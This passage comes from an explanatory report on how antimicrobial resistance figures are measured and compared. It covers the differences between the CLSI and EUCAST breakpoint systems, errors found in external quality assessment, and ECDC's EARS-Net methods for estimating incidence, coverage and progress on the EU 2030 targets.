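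| *P. aeruginosa* | Meropenem | 5.1% | 5.1% | 88.5% |

The effect varies widely by species and drug. Ciprofloxacin resistance in *K. pneumoniae* nearly triples, while ceftriaxone resistance in *E. coli* hardly changes. For 8 of the 14 species-drug pairs compared, the two tables gave the same result for more than 95% of isolates. Reports can also change while the resistance rate stays the same. With meropenem, nine of the 78 *P. aeruginosa* isolates went from S to I, which a count of R alone would miss.

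Most of the gap for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid arises because EUCAST has no I category for this drug. Of the 32.4 percentage points between the two *E. coli* rates, 24.5 are isolates that CLSI had classed as I, and only 7.9 are isolates it had classed as S. Adding I to R before comparing the rates helps for only one of the two drugs. It shrinks the gap for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid to 7.9 points but widens the gap for ciprofloxacin from 12.6 points to 19.2, because EUCAST's table also moves many ciprofloxacin isolates from S to I.

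Cusack and colleagues then searched the literature for articles whose main aim was to compare the two systems. Of the 20 they found, 19 reported significant discrepancies for at least one pair of species and drug. EUCAST's rules nearly always gave less susceptibility or more resistance. The notable exception was a study from India, in which more *E. coli* from urine counted as susceptible to two carbapenems under EUCAST. The direction of the effect is better evidence than the count, because an article may test dozens of pairs and needs only one discrepancy to be counted, and because comparisons that find no difference are less likely to be published. The same direction appeared in 53 further articles that used both sets of breakpoints for other purposes.

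### Why Zurich and Vientiane got different answers

Hombach, Bloemberg and Böttger, in *Effects of clinical breakpoint changes in CLSI guidelines 2010/2011 and EUCAST guidelines* (2012), had already made the same comparison with 3,713 isolates that their Zurich laboratory tested between January 2010 and May 2011. Amoxicillin-clavulanic acid resistance in *E. coli* was 6.6% under CLSI and 23.7% under EUCAST. The susceptible share was 76.3% under both, so the whole difference came from EUCAST's lack of an intermediate category for this drug. Ciprofloxacin resistance in *E. coli* differed by less than one point, at 27.5% under CLSI and 28.3% under EUCAST, whereas the Vientiane study found a gap of more than twelve points.

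The date of the Vientiane comparison explains a good part of this. It used 2018 tables, which fall in the short period when EUCAST's and CLSI's disk cut-offs for ciprofloxacin were far apart. In 2011 the cut-offs were close, with EUCAST requiring a zone of at least 22 mm for a susceptible result and CLSI at least 21 mm. EUCAST's tighter breakpoints took effect in 2017, and CLSI did not follow until 2019.

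The effect of a rule change also depends on the bacteria, because the change reclassifies only isolates that lie between the old and new cutoffs. A hospital where most *E. coli* are either fully susceptible or highly resistant will see little change in its resistance rate. Hombach and colleagues expected larger effects around the Mediterranean, where resistance is more common, and smaller ones in Scandinavia.

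They also noticed that the switch raised reported ciprofloxacin resistance in some close relatives of *E. coli* but not in *E. coli*. The rate rose from 12.0% to 17.5% in *K. pneumoniae* and from 2.6% to 6.0% in *Enterobacter cloacae*. Both organisations used one ciprofloxacin breakpoint for this whole family of gut bacteria. Apparently, wild-type *E. coli* give zones of 25 to 42 mm, while wild-type *E. cloacae* give zones of 20 to 38 mm, so some ordinary *E. cloacae* fall close to the breakpoint. The team suggested separate breakpoints for each species, which would remove this artefact but give laboratories many more numbers to look up.

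### What later revisions closed

An isolate of *E. coli* with a ciprofloxacin MIC of 2 mg/L shows what CLSI's 2019 revision did. The MIC breakpoints, in mg/L, are these:

| Table | S | I | R | Isolate at 2 mg/L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUCAST 2018 | 0.25 or less | 0.5 | above 0.5 | R |
| CLSI 2018 | 1 or less | 2 | 4 or more | I |
| EUCAST 2025 | 0.25 or less | 0.5 | above 0.5 | R |
| CLSI 2025 | 0.25 or less | 0.5 | 1 or more | R |

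In 2018, a ministry that counted only R as resistant would have included this isolate, at 2 mg/L, if its laboratories followed EUCAST, but not if they followed CLSI. The two systems disagreed even more about an isolate at 1 mg/L, which was R under EUCAST and S under CLSI. Their current tables use the same two breakpoints, so both isolates are now R in any laboratory that has updated. But in a country that follows CLSI, the isolate at 2 mg/L began to count as resistant in the year laboratories adopted the new table, which raised the reported national resistance rate.

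Cusack and colleagues thought that the 2019 values would have removed some, but not all, of the ciprofloxacin gap in Vientiane. Their data were zone diameters, and disk cut-offs do not match as closely as MIC cut-offs. *Breakpoint drift* (Sallam, 2025) compares CLSI's disk cut-offs from 2015 and 2025, and *External Quality Assessment (EQA) of laboratories participating in the European Antimicrobial Resistance* (Helwigh and Rebelo, 2025) lists EUCAST's for 2025. The cut-offs for *E. coli* and its relatives, in millimetres, are as follows. A zone between the two figures is classed as I.

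| Drug | CLSI 2015 | CLSI 2025 | EUCAST 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin | S from 21, R to 15 | S from 26, R to 21 | S from 25, R to 21 |
| Levofloxacin | S from 17, R to 13 | S from 21, R to 16 | S from 23, R to 18 |
| Gentamicin | S from 15, R to 12 | S from 18, R to 14 | S from 17, R to 16 |
| Amikacin | S from 17, R to 14 | S from 20, R to 16 | S from 18, R to 17 |

CLSI and EUCAST now use the same resistant breakpoint for ciprofloxacin, and they classify an isolate differently only if its zone is exactly 25 mm. CLSI's breakpoints for levofloxacin, a drug in the same class, have moved closer to EUCAST's but still differ. For gentamicin and amikacin, CLSI now requires a larger zone than EUCAST to classify an isolate as susceptible, although EUCAST still classifies more isolates as resistant. So the rule of thumb that EUCAST is stricter no longer holds for every drug.

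Some other gaps closed earlier, and others remain open. CLSI matched its ceftriaxone cut-offs to EUCAST's in 2010, which raised the resistance rate among the Zurich *E. coli* from 9.9% to 13.7%, the same rate as under EUCAST's. Ceftriaxone caused no trouble in Vientiane because of this change. For amoxicillin-clavulanic acid, EUCAST's 2025 table still has a single cut-off and no I category, so CLSI's R count for that drug will stay lower for as long as CLSI keeps a middle category.

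### A hospital that changed over

The University Hospital Zurich switched from CLSI's 2009 rules to EUCAST's on 1 July 2011. Wolfensberger, Sax and colleagues (2013), in *Change of Antibiotic Susceptibility Testing Guidelines from CLSI to EUCAST*, compared the year before with the year after, some 2,500 isolates in the first and 2,700 in the second. They then classified the second year's zones again by the old CLSI table, which separates what the bacteria did from what the rulebook did. These are percentages of susceptible isolates:

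| Species and drug | Year before, by CLSI | Year after, by CLSI | Year after, by EUCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P. aeruginosa*, meropenem | 79.7 | 88.1 | 78.3 |
| *E. coli*, cefepime | 97.1 | 95.8 | 93.1 |
| *E. coli*, amoxicillin-clavulanic acid | 81.3 | 85.3 | 87.9 |
| *E. coli*, ceftriaxone | 87.8 | 92.7 | 92.5 |

A doctor reading the hospital's published figures would have seen only the first and last columns. For meropenem, these show no change, but susceptibility measured by a constant rule rose by more than eight points, so the new rulebook hid an improvement. For cefepime, another cephalosporin, the published figures show a significant fall, most of which comes from the switch, because EUCAST required a zone of 24 mm for S where CLSI had required 18 mm. The switch exaggerated a real rise for amoxicillin-clavulanic acid and made no difference for ceftriaxone, as for most of the 39 pairs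 in the study.

Wolfensberger and colleagues describe the meropenem improvement as a true change in the bacteria. With 39 pairs, a couple would be statistically significant by chance, but results for *P. aeruginosa* also improved for imipenem and ciprofloxacin, so chance is not the most likely explanation. Later revisions did little to narrow the gaps in the short run. Under the two organisations' 2013 tables, the gap was still eight points for meropenem and unchanged for cefepime.

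The two Zurich studies, both from the same institute, found seemingly opposite effects of EUCAST's rules on amoxicillin-clavulanic acid results. Both are right, because they counted different categories. Hombach's team counted only R and found that resistance in *E. coli* more than tripled, because the I category disappeared. Wolfensberger's team counted I and R together as "non-susceptible" and found that susceptibility rose slightly, because EUCAST's cutoff for S was a millimetre more lenient than CLSI's.

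### Breakpoint drift

Sallam calls the gradual effect of such revisions on resistance trends "breakpoint drift". Similarly, if doctors lower the cut-off for hypertension, more people have hypertension the next day even though nobody's blood pressure has changed. An *E. coli* isolate with a 21 mm zone around the ciprofloxacin disk was susceptible by CLSI's 2015 table and is resistant by its 2025 table.

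Since most revisions have tightened the breakpoints, drift should usually make resistance appear to rise faster than it does. Sallam's article, an opinion piece that relies on Hombach's data, does not estimate how much of the reported worldwide rise is due to drift, and it does not dispute that resistance is really increasing. The Zurich figures suggest that any single estimate would be misleading, because the effect was large for a few drugs and absent for most.

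Sallam's easiest proposal to implement is to print the version of the breakpoints beside each result in a surveillance report, as in "R[EUCAST2021]", so that readers can see where the rules changed. This is worth doing, but the label would only show readers that two figures are not comparable, without giving them a way to convert one into the other.

To convert them, someone has to go back to the measurements. If a laboratory has kept its MICs or zone diameters, it can classify every year's isolates by one table and redraw the curve whenever the table changes. That is what the teams in Vientiane and Zurich did, and it costs little more than the time of someone who can handle the database. It has three practical limits:

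- The raw values must exist. A network that has collected mainly the letters S, I and R, as EARS-Net has, cannot reclassify anything.
- The values must be fine enough. If a machine tested ciprofloxacin only from 1 mg/L upwards, it recorded "1 or less" for every isolate that did not grow, and no one can now tell which of them were above 0.25.
- The test must match the table. Hombach's team left out cefotaxime, ceftazidime and piperacillin-tazobactam because CLSI's and EUCAST's disks for them hold different amounts of drug.

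Where old values are missing, Sallam suggests retesting frozen isolates or, if the isolates are gone too, adjusting the old rates with a model built on known MIC distributions. Retesting gives a proper answer but takes a lot of work. The model's accuracy depends on its assumption that the lost isolates were spread along the MIC scale like those in the reference collection, and the contrast between Zurich and Vientiane is a reason to doubt that.

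The other remedy, which is not on Sallam's list, is to count by ECOFF, which does not change when doses or clinical breakpoints do. Each ECOFF also applies to a single species, which avoids the *E. cloacae* problem. But an ECOFF does not measure clinical resistance. For ciprofloxacin and *E. coli*, counting by ECOFF can give a rate more than three times the clinical one, and a health minister who confused the two would think the drug far less useful than it is. Laboratories would also have to use disks or test much lower concentrations than treatment requires, since a panel that starts at 0.25 mg/L cannot show whether an isolate is above an ECOFF of 0.03 mg/L.

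Re-reading stored values is probably the better choice for a single hospital following its own trend, because the result is still relevant to treatment. The ECOFF has an advantage for comparing countries, because it doesn't require agreement on doses. Neither remedy corrects the error when a laboratory measures the wrong value.

### Six strains in the post

External quality assessment (EQA) is the usual check on that. An organiser sends the same strains to many laboratories, which test them by their routine methods and return their results. The organiser already has the expected results to compare them with. The Technical University of Denmark runs this exercise for EARS-Net every year.

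In June 2025, 977 laboratories in 29 countries received six strains for the EARS-Net external quality assessment (EQA): two of *Acinetobacter baumannii* and one each of *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae*, *Staphylococcus aureus* and *Streptococcus pneumoniae*. The 895 laboratories that replied identified the species correctly 99.7% of the time, according to ECDC's *‘Summary report on EARS-Net EQA 2025’ published by the European Union Reference* (2026). They also submitted 56,924 interpretations, each an S, I or R for a particular strain and drug, and 94.4% were correct. Another 2.6% were major errors, in which a laboratory reported R for an isolate that was S or I. The remaining 3.0% were reports of S or I for a resistant isolate, which are called very major errors because a patient may then get a drug that does not work.

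The average covers 86 combinations of the six strains and their drugs, and accuracy varied widely among them. At least 95% of the answers were right for 68 combinations, but 80% or fewer were right for seven, which is below the level the organisers call "satisfactory".

Laboratories had scored 91.7% the year before, according to ECDC's *External quality assessment (EQA) of performance of laboratories participating in the European*. The rise to 94.4% can't be called an improvement, because the two exercises used different sets of strains. The organisers of the 2024 exercise had deliberately reused a difficult *K. pneumoniae* strain and an *E. coli* strain that had caused the most errors in both 2022 and 2023. Repeated strains allow a fair comparison, and ECDC found that laboratories had got no better at testing these two against beta-lactams, the large group of antibiotics that includes penicillins,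 cephalosporins and carbapenems.

### Which combinations went wrong

ECDC's announcement does not name the seven European combinations. Italy supplied 199 laboratories and almost a quarter of all the interpretations, so most of the seven are probably among the nine combinations for which Helwigh and Rebelo report Italian error rates above 20%.

| Strain | Drug | Expected result | R if | Wrong in Italy |
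|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae* | Meropenem-vaborbactam | 8 mg/L, S | above 8 | 87.4% (false R) |
| *K. pneumoniae* | Levofloxacin | 1 mg/L, I | above 1 | 71.2% (false R) |
| *A. baumannii*, first strain | Amikacin | 16 mg/L, R | above 8 | 60.8% (missed R) |
| *K. pneumoniae* | Cefiderocol | 18 mm, R | below 23 mm | 31.8% (missed R) |
| *E. coli* | Cefiderocol | 16 mm, R | below 23 mm | 30.9% (missed R) |
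| *E. coli* | Meropenem-vaborbactam | above 16 mg/L, R | above 8 | 26.1% (missed R) |
| *A. baumannii*, second strain | Cefiderocol | 19 mm, I | no firm breakpoint | 25.9% (false R) |
| *K. pneumoniae* | Amikacin | 16 mg/L, R | above 8 | 23.2% (missed R) |
| *A. baumannii*, first strain | Gentamicin | 4 mg/L, S | above 4 | 20.4% (false R) |

Five of the nine combinations have an expected MIC within one doubling step of a different category (S, I or R), and a single step is the normal error of the test. The organisers mark such combinations as "difficult" and deduct no points for a false R. Still, chance alone does not explain the top of the table. If readings scattered around 1 mg/L, many would be 1 or below, and most laboratories would have reported levofloxacin as I or S. Since 71% reported R, the routine methods must have given consistently higher readings for this strain than the reference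 tests did. They seem to have given low readings for amikacin with the first *A. baumannii* strain. Helwigh and Rebelo advise laboratories to watch the composition of the growth medium when testing aminoglycosides, the class that includes amikacin.

The expected answer is doubtful for the test with the worst result. The *K. pneumoniae* strain makes NDM-1, an enzyme that destroys carbapenems. Vaborbactam protects meropenem from some such enzymes but not from NDM. The expected MIC was 16 mg/L for meropenem alone and 8 for the combination. These values are one step apart and so practically the same, but the breakpoint falls between them, which makes meropenem alone R and the combination S. In a talk to Nordic laboratories, *How to use Quality control to increase AST quality in your lab?*, Rantakokko-Jalava, Holmgaard and Haugan (2026) pointed out that vaborbactam should not help against a strain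 with NDM, whatever the expected result. The seven in eight Italian answers counted as errors were probably safer for a patient.

An organiser's "truth" is also a measurement, though a careful one. The Danish team tested every strain, two reference laboratories in Sweden and Australia confirmed the results, and the team checked them against the strains' genomes. Even with these checks, an MIC is exact only to within one doubling step.

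The *E. coli* strain carries another NDM enzyme. Closeness to a breakpoint can't explain the errors on this strain, because every expected result was at least two doublings or 4 mm away from one. For meropenem, 13.3% of the Italian answers were S or I, although the MIC was above 16 mg/L. Of the 197 Italian laboratories that identified the strain correctly, 90 made at least one very major error on it, and only 16 of those 90 said they would have sent it to a reference laboratory. Finnish and Norwegian laboratories made the same mistakes, and Swedish laboratories made fewer. Rantakokko-Jalava and colleagues recommend a second, more cautious cut-off for meropenem, so that any isolate with a zone under 28 mm is checked for such enzymes, even if it is formally S.

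Some errors come from the choice of method. EUCAST recommends disks for cefiderocol because all the commercial MIC tests have problems, and it accepts only broth microdilution for colistin. Yet some of the 15.9% of Italian laboratories that missed colistin resistance in *A. baumannii* had used machines or gradient strips. In Italy and all five Nordic countries, disks produced a higher share of correct answers than broth microdilution, the reference method. But laboratories tend to keep broth microdilution for drugs that are hard to test, so the two methods were probably not used on the same mix of drugs.

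Laboratories in a country that has adopted one standard can still use different versions of it. Participants were supposed to use EUCAST's 2025 tables, and 167 of the 199 Italian laboratories did. Another 23 used the 2024 tables, two used older ones, and seven used some other version.

The laboratories made few errors on ordinary questions. The *S. aureus* strain was MRSA, which is resistant to methicillin and related drugs, and 181 of the 199 Italian laboratories answered every question about it correctly. A published MRSA rate is therefore more reliable than a published resistance rate for cefiderocol, or for amikacin in *Acinetobacter*.

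### What error does to a rate

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5% of a country's isolates are resistant to a drug, and that its laboratories misread 3% of susceptible isolates as resistant and 5% of resistant ones as susceptible. Out of 10,000 isolates, 500 are resistant, and the laboratories detect 475 of them. They also report 285 of the 9,500 susceptible isolates as resistant. The country therefore publishes a resistance rate of 7.6% (760 in 10,000), about one and a half times the true rate, and more than a third of the isolates it reports as resistant are susceptible.

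In general, if *p* is the true rate, *f* the share of susceptible isolates misread as resistant, and *m* the share of resistant isolates missed, then

measured rate = *p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

With the same *f* and *m* as before:

| True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 12.2% |
| 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 58.2% |

When resistance is rare, most isolates are susceptible, so misreading even a small share of them as resistant can greatly inflate the published rate. At a true rate of 37.5%, these errors are cancelled by resistant isolates misread as susceptible, and above that the published rate is too low. The inflation matters most for the resistance that health authorities fear most, such as carbapenem resistance in places where it is still uncommon. Trends are distorted less than levels. If laboratories keep making errors at the same rate, a true rise from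 5% to 10% appears as a rise of 4.6 points. Comparisons between countries are less reliable. If a neighbour with the same true rate of 5% misreads only 1% of susceptible isolates, it will publish 5.7% against the first country's 7.6%, a gap due entirely to laboratory error.

The EQA's 2.6% and 3.0% are shares of all the interpretations, whereas *f* is a share of the susceptible isolates and *m* a share of the resistant ones, so the EQA figures can't be used directly as *f* and *m*. In the 2025 exercise the expected answer was R for 56 of the 86 combinations. If laboratories had tested all 86 equally often, 2.6% of all interpretations would be about 7.5% of those where the expected answer was S or I, and 3.0% would be about 4.6% of those where it was R. With those values in the formula, a country with 5% resistance would measure nearly 12%.

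That figure is not believable either, because the strains were not typical. The organisers chose them for their resistance, and several lay next to a breakpoint. In Italy, two thirds of major errors came from the single *K. pneumoniae* strain. Sending one borderline strain to 895 laboratories shows how well they test it, but very little about how often such strains turn up in patients. A laboratory may also take extra care when it knows it is being assessed, or test drugs it would normally leave to a specialist.

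ECDC saw no systematic over- or underestimation of resistance in the answers to the 2024 exercise, where major errors came to 4.1% and very major errors to 4.2%. But in a population where 95% of isolates are susceptible, equal error rates in the two directions produce many more false resistant results than false susceptible ones, so the published rate comes out too high. To estimate *f* and *m* properly, a reference laboratory would have to retest a random sample of the ordinary isolates behind a country's figures, separately for each species and drug.

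## How does Europe make national figures comparable?

ECDC, which runs the European network EARS-Net, tries to make national resistance figures comparable by limiting the results it accepts, though each limit leaves out real infections. It relies on these limits because nobody could retest the 474,364 isolates behind Europe's figures for 2024.

The network began in 1998 with money from the European Commission and the Dutch health ministry, and ECDC took it over in 2010. It relies on tests that hospitals already do to treat their patients. National institutes collect the results and send them to ECDC once a year. For 2024, 1,993 laboratories provided data from all 30 countries of the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, according to ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* (2025).

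### What EARS-Net leaves out

ECDC accepts isolates only from blood and from cerebrospinal fluid, which surrounds the brain and spinal cord. More than 99% come from blood. Both fluids are normally sterile, so bacteria found in them are probably causing disease. Urine and wound samples would add many more isolates, but countries differ in which patients they test. Where doctors send a urine sample only after the first antibiotic has failed, the laboratory finds a higher share of resistant strains than where they send one from every patient with symptoms. Because ECDC excludes these samples, a health ministry can't use EARS-Net to learn how well a drug works against bladder infections, which are far more common than bloodstream infections.

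The network covers eight species: *E. coli*, *K. pneumoniae*, *P. aeruginosa*, *Acinetobacter*, *S. aureus*, *S. pneumoniae* and two enterococci. ECDC uses separate systems to follow some others, such as *Salmonella* and the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and gonorrhoea. But a dangerous strain can appear in a species that no routine system covers. A sister network recently investigated *Providencia stuartii* that made carbapenem-destroying enzymes, and concluded that Europe needed systematic surveillance of it.

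For each species, ECDC counts only a patient's first isolate of the year. Without this rule, someone who spent two months in intensive care and had ten positive blood cultures would count ten times, and such patients often carry resistant bacteria. But the rule misses some resistance. If a patient's *E. coli* is susceptible in January and resistant in June, only the January isolate counts.

Starting with the 2019 data, ECDC has accepted only results interpreted with EUCAST's clinical breakpoints. Before that, it encouraged laboratories to use them but also accepted results based on other rules. This requirement removes differences like those found between the two rulebooks in Vientiane and Zurich, but it excludes any laboratory that still follows CLSI.

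### Ireland's two sets of figures

Two Irish laboratories were still using CLSI's rules at the end of 2024. Ireland's Health Protection Surveillance Centre (HPSC) includes their results in its national report but can't send them to ECDC. HPSC's *Antimicrobial Resistance (EARS-Net) Data in Ireland* therefore warns readers that its numbers, percentages and rates will differ from those ECDC publishes for the same year. HPSC proposes to accept only EUCAST laboratories starting with the 2025 data. That would remove the discrepancy, but if the two laboratories did not switch, the national figures would also exclude their patients.

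Ireland also lost data because four laboratories, two of them serving large specialist hospitals, were short of staff and sent nothing for 2024. The share of the population covered fell from 96% to 82%, and the number of isolates fell by 12%, from 6,980 to 6,138. The 31 laboratories that reported in both years found 4% more isolates in 2024 than in 2023. Someone looking only at the national totals would have thought bloodstream infections were becoming less common.

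### From isolates to an incidence

ECDC corrects for missing laboratories when it estimates incidence, the number of resistant bloodstream infections per 100,000 people in a year:

incidence = resistant isolates / (population × coverage) × 100,000

Coverage is the share of the population served by the laboratories that report. Suppose a country of 10 million people reports 300 resistant isolates and estimates its coverage at 60%. By that estimate, the laboratories serve 6 million people and the incidence is 5.0 per 100,000. If the true coverage is 50%, they serve 5 million and the incidence is 6.0, which is 20% higher for the same number of isolates.

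Coverage is hard to know exactly because hospitals' catchment areas overlap and patients travel for treatment. Each country makes its own estimate. ECDC puts Ireland's coverage for 2024 at 85%, above HPSC's 82%, even though ECDC does not receive the CLSI laboratories' results. A difference of this size can decide whether a country meets its target. Ireland's target for one kind of resistant *E. coli* is 7.45 infections per 100,000, and ECDC's estimate for 2024 is 7.54. If coverage had been estimated at 87%, the same isolates would have given a rate of about 7.4, and Ireland would have met the target.

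The share of a country's population covered by surveillance can differ by species. In ECDC's country summaries, which begin with *Austria*, the Belgian laboratories that report *S. pneumoniae* cover 91% of the population, and those that report the other species cover 40%. Austria gave no coverage figure for 2020 or 2021. When a year has no figure, ECDC uses the one from the nearest year that does.

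To get a figure for the whole EU, ECDC divides each country's count by its coverage, adds up the results and divides by the EU's population. An isolate from Denmark, which has full coverage, counts as one infection. An isolate from Poland, where coverage is 20%, counts as five, and one from Romania, where it is 15%, counts as almost seven. This is the right correction if the missing hospitals resemble the reporting ones. Romania, however, rates its data as poorly representative of its regions, its hospitals and the bacteria that infect their patients.

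### Incidence and percentage

ECDC also publishes the percentage of isolates that are resistant, which needs no estimate of coverage within a country. For the European average, it weights each country's percentage by population. The two measures can move in opposite directions, as these figures for the EU and EEA show:

| Species and drug | Incidence, 2020 | Incidence, 2024 | Resistant, 2020 | Resistant, 2024 |
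|---|---|---|---|---|
| *K. pneumoniae*, carbapenems | 2.34 | 3.46 | 10.0% | 11.3% |
| *K. pneumoniae*, third-generation cephalosporins | 6.75 | 9.03 | 33.9% | 32.9% |
| *E. coli*, fluoroquinolones | 13.48 | 15.71 | 23.8% | 22.5% |
| *S. aureus*, methicillin (MRSA) | 4.68 | 4.43 | 16.7% | 14.2% |

*K. pneumoniae* infections resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, such as ceftriaxone, became a third more common, but susceptible infections increased even faster, so the resistant percentage fell. A doctor choosing a drug before the test result arrives needs the percentage, while a ministry that wants to know how many people fall ill with resistant bacteria needs the incidence. Between 2020 and 2024, the incidence rose for 70% of the species-drug combinations that ECDC follows, but the resistant percentage rose for only 26%.

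Most of the increase in carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections came from an increase in *K. pneumoniae* infections of every kind. The incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* rose by 48%. Over the same years, the incidence of all *K. pneumoniae* isolates rose by 32%, while the percentage that were resistant rose by about an eighth. ECDC suggests that Europe may have more people vulnerable to severe infection because of ageing, invasive treatment and weakened immune systems. Hospitals may also have taken more blood cultures and found infections they would once have missed.

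New laboratories can shift the percentage too, if their patients differ from those of the older ones. ECDC checks for this by repeating its trend tests with only the 791 laboratories that reported every year from 2020 to 2024. Most trends also appear in this smaller group. But the share of *S. pneumoniae* with reduced susceptibility to penicillin, which rose from 15.5% to 17.3% across all laboratories, shows no significant trend there, so changes in which laboratories report may explain part of that rise.

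### What remains uncorrected

ECDC uses the S, I or R category that each laboratory reported, because MICs are missing for much of the data. This means it can't correct for changed or outdated breakpoints. The annual EQA gives some idea of the error, but some laboratories that supply data don't take part. The way ECDC combines results for different drugs can also affect the figures. It counts an isolate as carbapenem-resistant if either imipenem or meropenem is R, so a laboratory that tests both has two chances to find resistance.

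Differences in how often doctors take blood cultures are probably a bigger problem. Danish hospitals took 266 sets per 1,000 patient-days in 2024, while Bulgarian hospitals took 12. Spain reported 588, though countries do not all define a set or a patient-day the same way. Bulgaria had the EU's lowest estimated incidence of *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins, 3.75 per 100,000 compared with Denmark's 6.09, but Denmark may just be finding a larger share of its infections. Hospitals that take few cultures may also reserve them for very ill patients or those whose first antibiotic has failed. In that case their resistant percentage will be too high and their incidence too low. ECDC publishes the culture rates but does not adjust the results for them.

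France sent no isolate-level data for 2023 except for *S. pneumoniae*, so ECDC left France out of the 2023 European figures for the other species in its 2024 report. In its 2025 report, ECDC instead estimated the missing numbers of resistant and susceptible isolates by drawing a straight line between the French figures for 2022 and 2024. It used these artificial isolates only in the European totals and gave no French result for 2023.

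France's absence from the earlier figures appears to have raised the European average considerably. HPSC, using those figures, gives the 2023 average for carbapenem resistance in *K. pneumoniae* as 13.3%, while ECDC's later report gives 11.5% for the same year. For *Acinetobacter*, the average dropped from 40.1% to 34.6%. Countries may also have corrected their old data, but France has a large population and little carbapenem resistance, so leaving it out would push the average up. A reader who took the 2023 figure from the old report and the 2024 figure from the new one would see *K. pneumoniae* resistance fall by two points, mostly because the 2023 figure differs between the reports.

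The United Kingdom dropped out of the series in 2020, when it left the EU. ECDC has also removed UK results for earlier years from its current tables, so the figures for 2019 and 2024 are both for the EU without the UK. European averages in older reports still include the UK, so they are not comparable with current ones.

### The 2030 targets

In 2023 the Council of the EU recommended three targets for resistant bloodstream infections by 2030, measured against 2019. Two more targets concern antibiotic use. ECDC published the 2025 results in November 2026. The changes in the last column are from Europa Press' *Europa registra un aumento de infecciones sanguíneas por 'K. pneumoniae'* (2026), and the other figures are infections per 100,000 people in the EU.

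| Infection | 2019 | 2024 | Target for 2030 | Change by 2024 | Change by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRSA | 5.63 | 4.48 | 4.79 (−15%) | −20.4% | −19% |
| *E. coli* resistant to third-generation cephalosporins | 10.42 | 11.03 | 9.38 (−10%) | +5.9% | +16.4% |
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* | 2.18 | 3.51 | 2.07 (−5%) | +61.0% | +72% |

MRSA is still below its target, but it has risen for two years in a row. The *E. coli* figure worsened most between 2024 and 2025. If the 2019 baseline has not changed, the incidence rose by about 10% in that year, more than in the previous five years combined. The net change from 2019 to 2024 was small because the incidence fell sharply during the COVID-19 pandemic, to 7.32 in 2021, and then rose by half by 2024. *Antimicrobial consumption and resistance targets remain largely unmet 5 years before 2030* (Giske, Högberg and colleagues, 2026) describes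 progress towards the five targets as divergent, with some improvement in antibiotic use.

Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections have risen sharply in the EU, but unevenly. ECDC estimates that there were 6,017 more of them in 2024 than in 2019, with Romania accounting for 2,492 and Poland for 1,361, together almost two thirds. These two countries have the lowest coverage, so ECDC multiplies the number of isolates they report by five or more. In the other 25 countries together, infections rose by a little over a quarter, based on the same estimates and national population figures. That is far from the 5% reduction the EU wants. The increase was statistically significant in 18 EU countries, including Portugal, where coverage is 98% and the incidence rose from 2.93 to 4.22. The direction of the European trend is therefore well supported, but the 61% figure depends heavily on a small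 sample of hospitals in two countries.

### What a government can conclude

A government can trust very large differences between countries. The estimated incidence of carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* is 20.31 per 100,000 in Romania and 0.02 in Ireland. Errors in coverage and differences in blood-culture rates could change a figure severalfold, but they could not plausibly produce a thousandfold gap, so Romania has a serious problem whatever its true coverage is. The same data can't show whether Austria, with 7.90 resistant *E. coli* infections per 100,000, is doing worse than Ireland, with 7.54.

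A government tracking its own trend should look at the number of infections as well as the percentage change. Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections rose by 1,140% in Slovenia between 2019 and 2024, or 12 more infections a year. In Ireland they fell by 82%, or four infections. Slovenia's rise was statistically significant and continued over several years, so it deserves attention, but Ireland's fall could easily be chance.

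The figures provide little evidence about causes. In May 2025 the EU's Health Security Committee, which represents the member states, said the pandemic and the transfer of patients from Ukraine may have helped carbapenem-resistant bacteria spread. But ECDC says EARS-Net can't measure how much the war has contributed. Likewise, a country that meets its MRSA target can't credit a particular policy without other evidence. ECDC takes the wide differences between countries as a sign that better infection control and more careful prescribing could reduce resistance. This is a reasonable basis for action, especially where incidence is high and rising, because hospitals can isolate infected patients and clean wards without knowing the exact rate.

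### The rest of the region

The WHO European Region extends well beyond the EU, into Central Asia. A second network, the Central Asian and European Surveillance of Antimicrobial Resistance (CAESAR), collects data from countries outside the EU and EEA. It covers the same eight species as EARS-Net and uses compatible methods. Until the 2019 data, ECDC accepted *S. aureus* and enterococci only from blood, but it now also accepts them from cerebrospinal fluid to match CAESAR.

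ECDC and WHO Regional Office for Europe's *Surveillance of antimicrobial resistance in Europe, 2024 data* (2025) combines data from EARS-Net and CAESAR but urges caution in comparing countries. CAESAR received 136,687 isolates from 412 laboratories in 14 countries for 2024. Only one of those countries rated its data as highly representative of its regions, hospitals and infections, and three rated theirs low on all three counts. In EARS-Net, 23 of 30 countries rated their data as highly representative on all three. The CAESAR countries with less representative data also took fewer blood cultures, averaging 7.3 sets per 1,000 patient-days compared with 19.3 in the others.

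Resistance generally increases from north to south and from west to east. Kommersant's *ВОЗ выразила беспокойство из-за роста заражений супербактерией в ЕС* (November 2026) reported WHO's latest figures for 43 countries. In ten of them, mostly in the south and east, at least half of the *K. pneumoniae* isolates were resistant to carbapenems, while in some others the share was below 1%. Fewer blood cultures in the east may exaggerate the difference but are unlikely to explain a gap that wide. In 16 of the 48 countries WHO assessed, the authorities still gather results from individual hospitals without combining them into national figures or reporting them in a standard form.

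## What can be said about the world when many countries have little data?

ECDC can refuse results that do not fit its rules because the countries in its network already have laboratories that test blood cultures every day. The World Health Organization (WHO) can't be as strict because its Global Antimicrobial Resistance and Use Surveillance System (GLASS), launched in 2015, also has to serve countries that are still setting up their first laboratories. WHO therefore accepts a wider range of data and uses a statistical model to correct for some of the differences.

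### What countries send

Countries join GLASS voluntarily. According to WHO's *GLASS manual for antimicrobial resistance surveillance in common bacteria causing human infection* (2023), a country that enrols names a coordinating centre and a reference laboratory, and can start with a single surveillance site, usually a hospital. Once a year it sends WHO its results in one of two forms:

- National totals give the number of S, I and R isolates for each species, drug and type of sample. The country splits them by age group, sex and whether the infection began in hospital.
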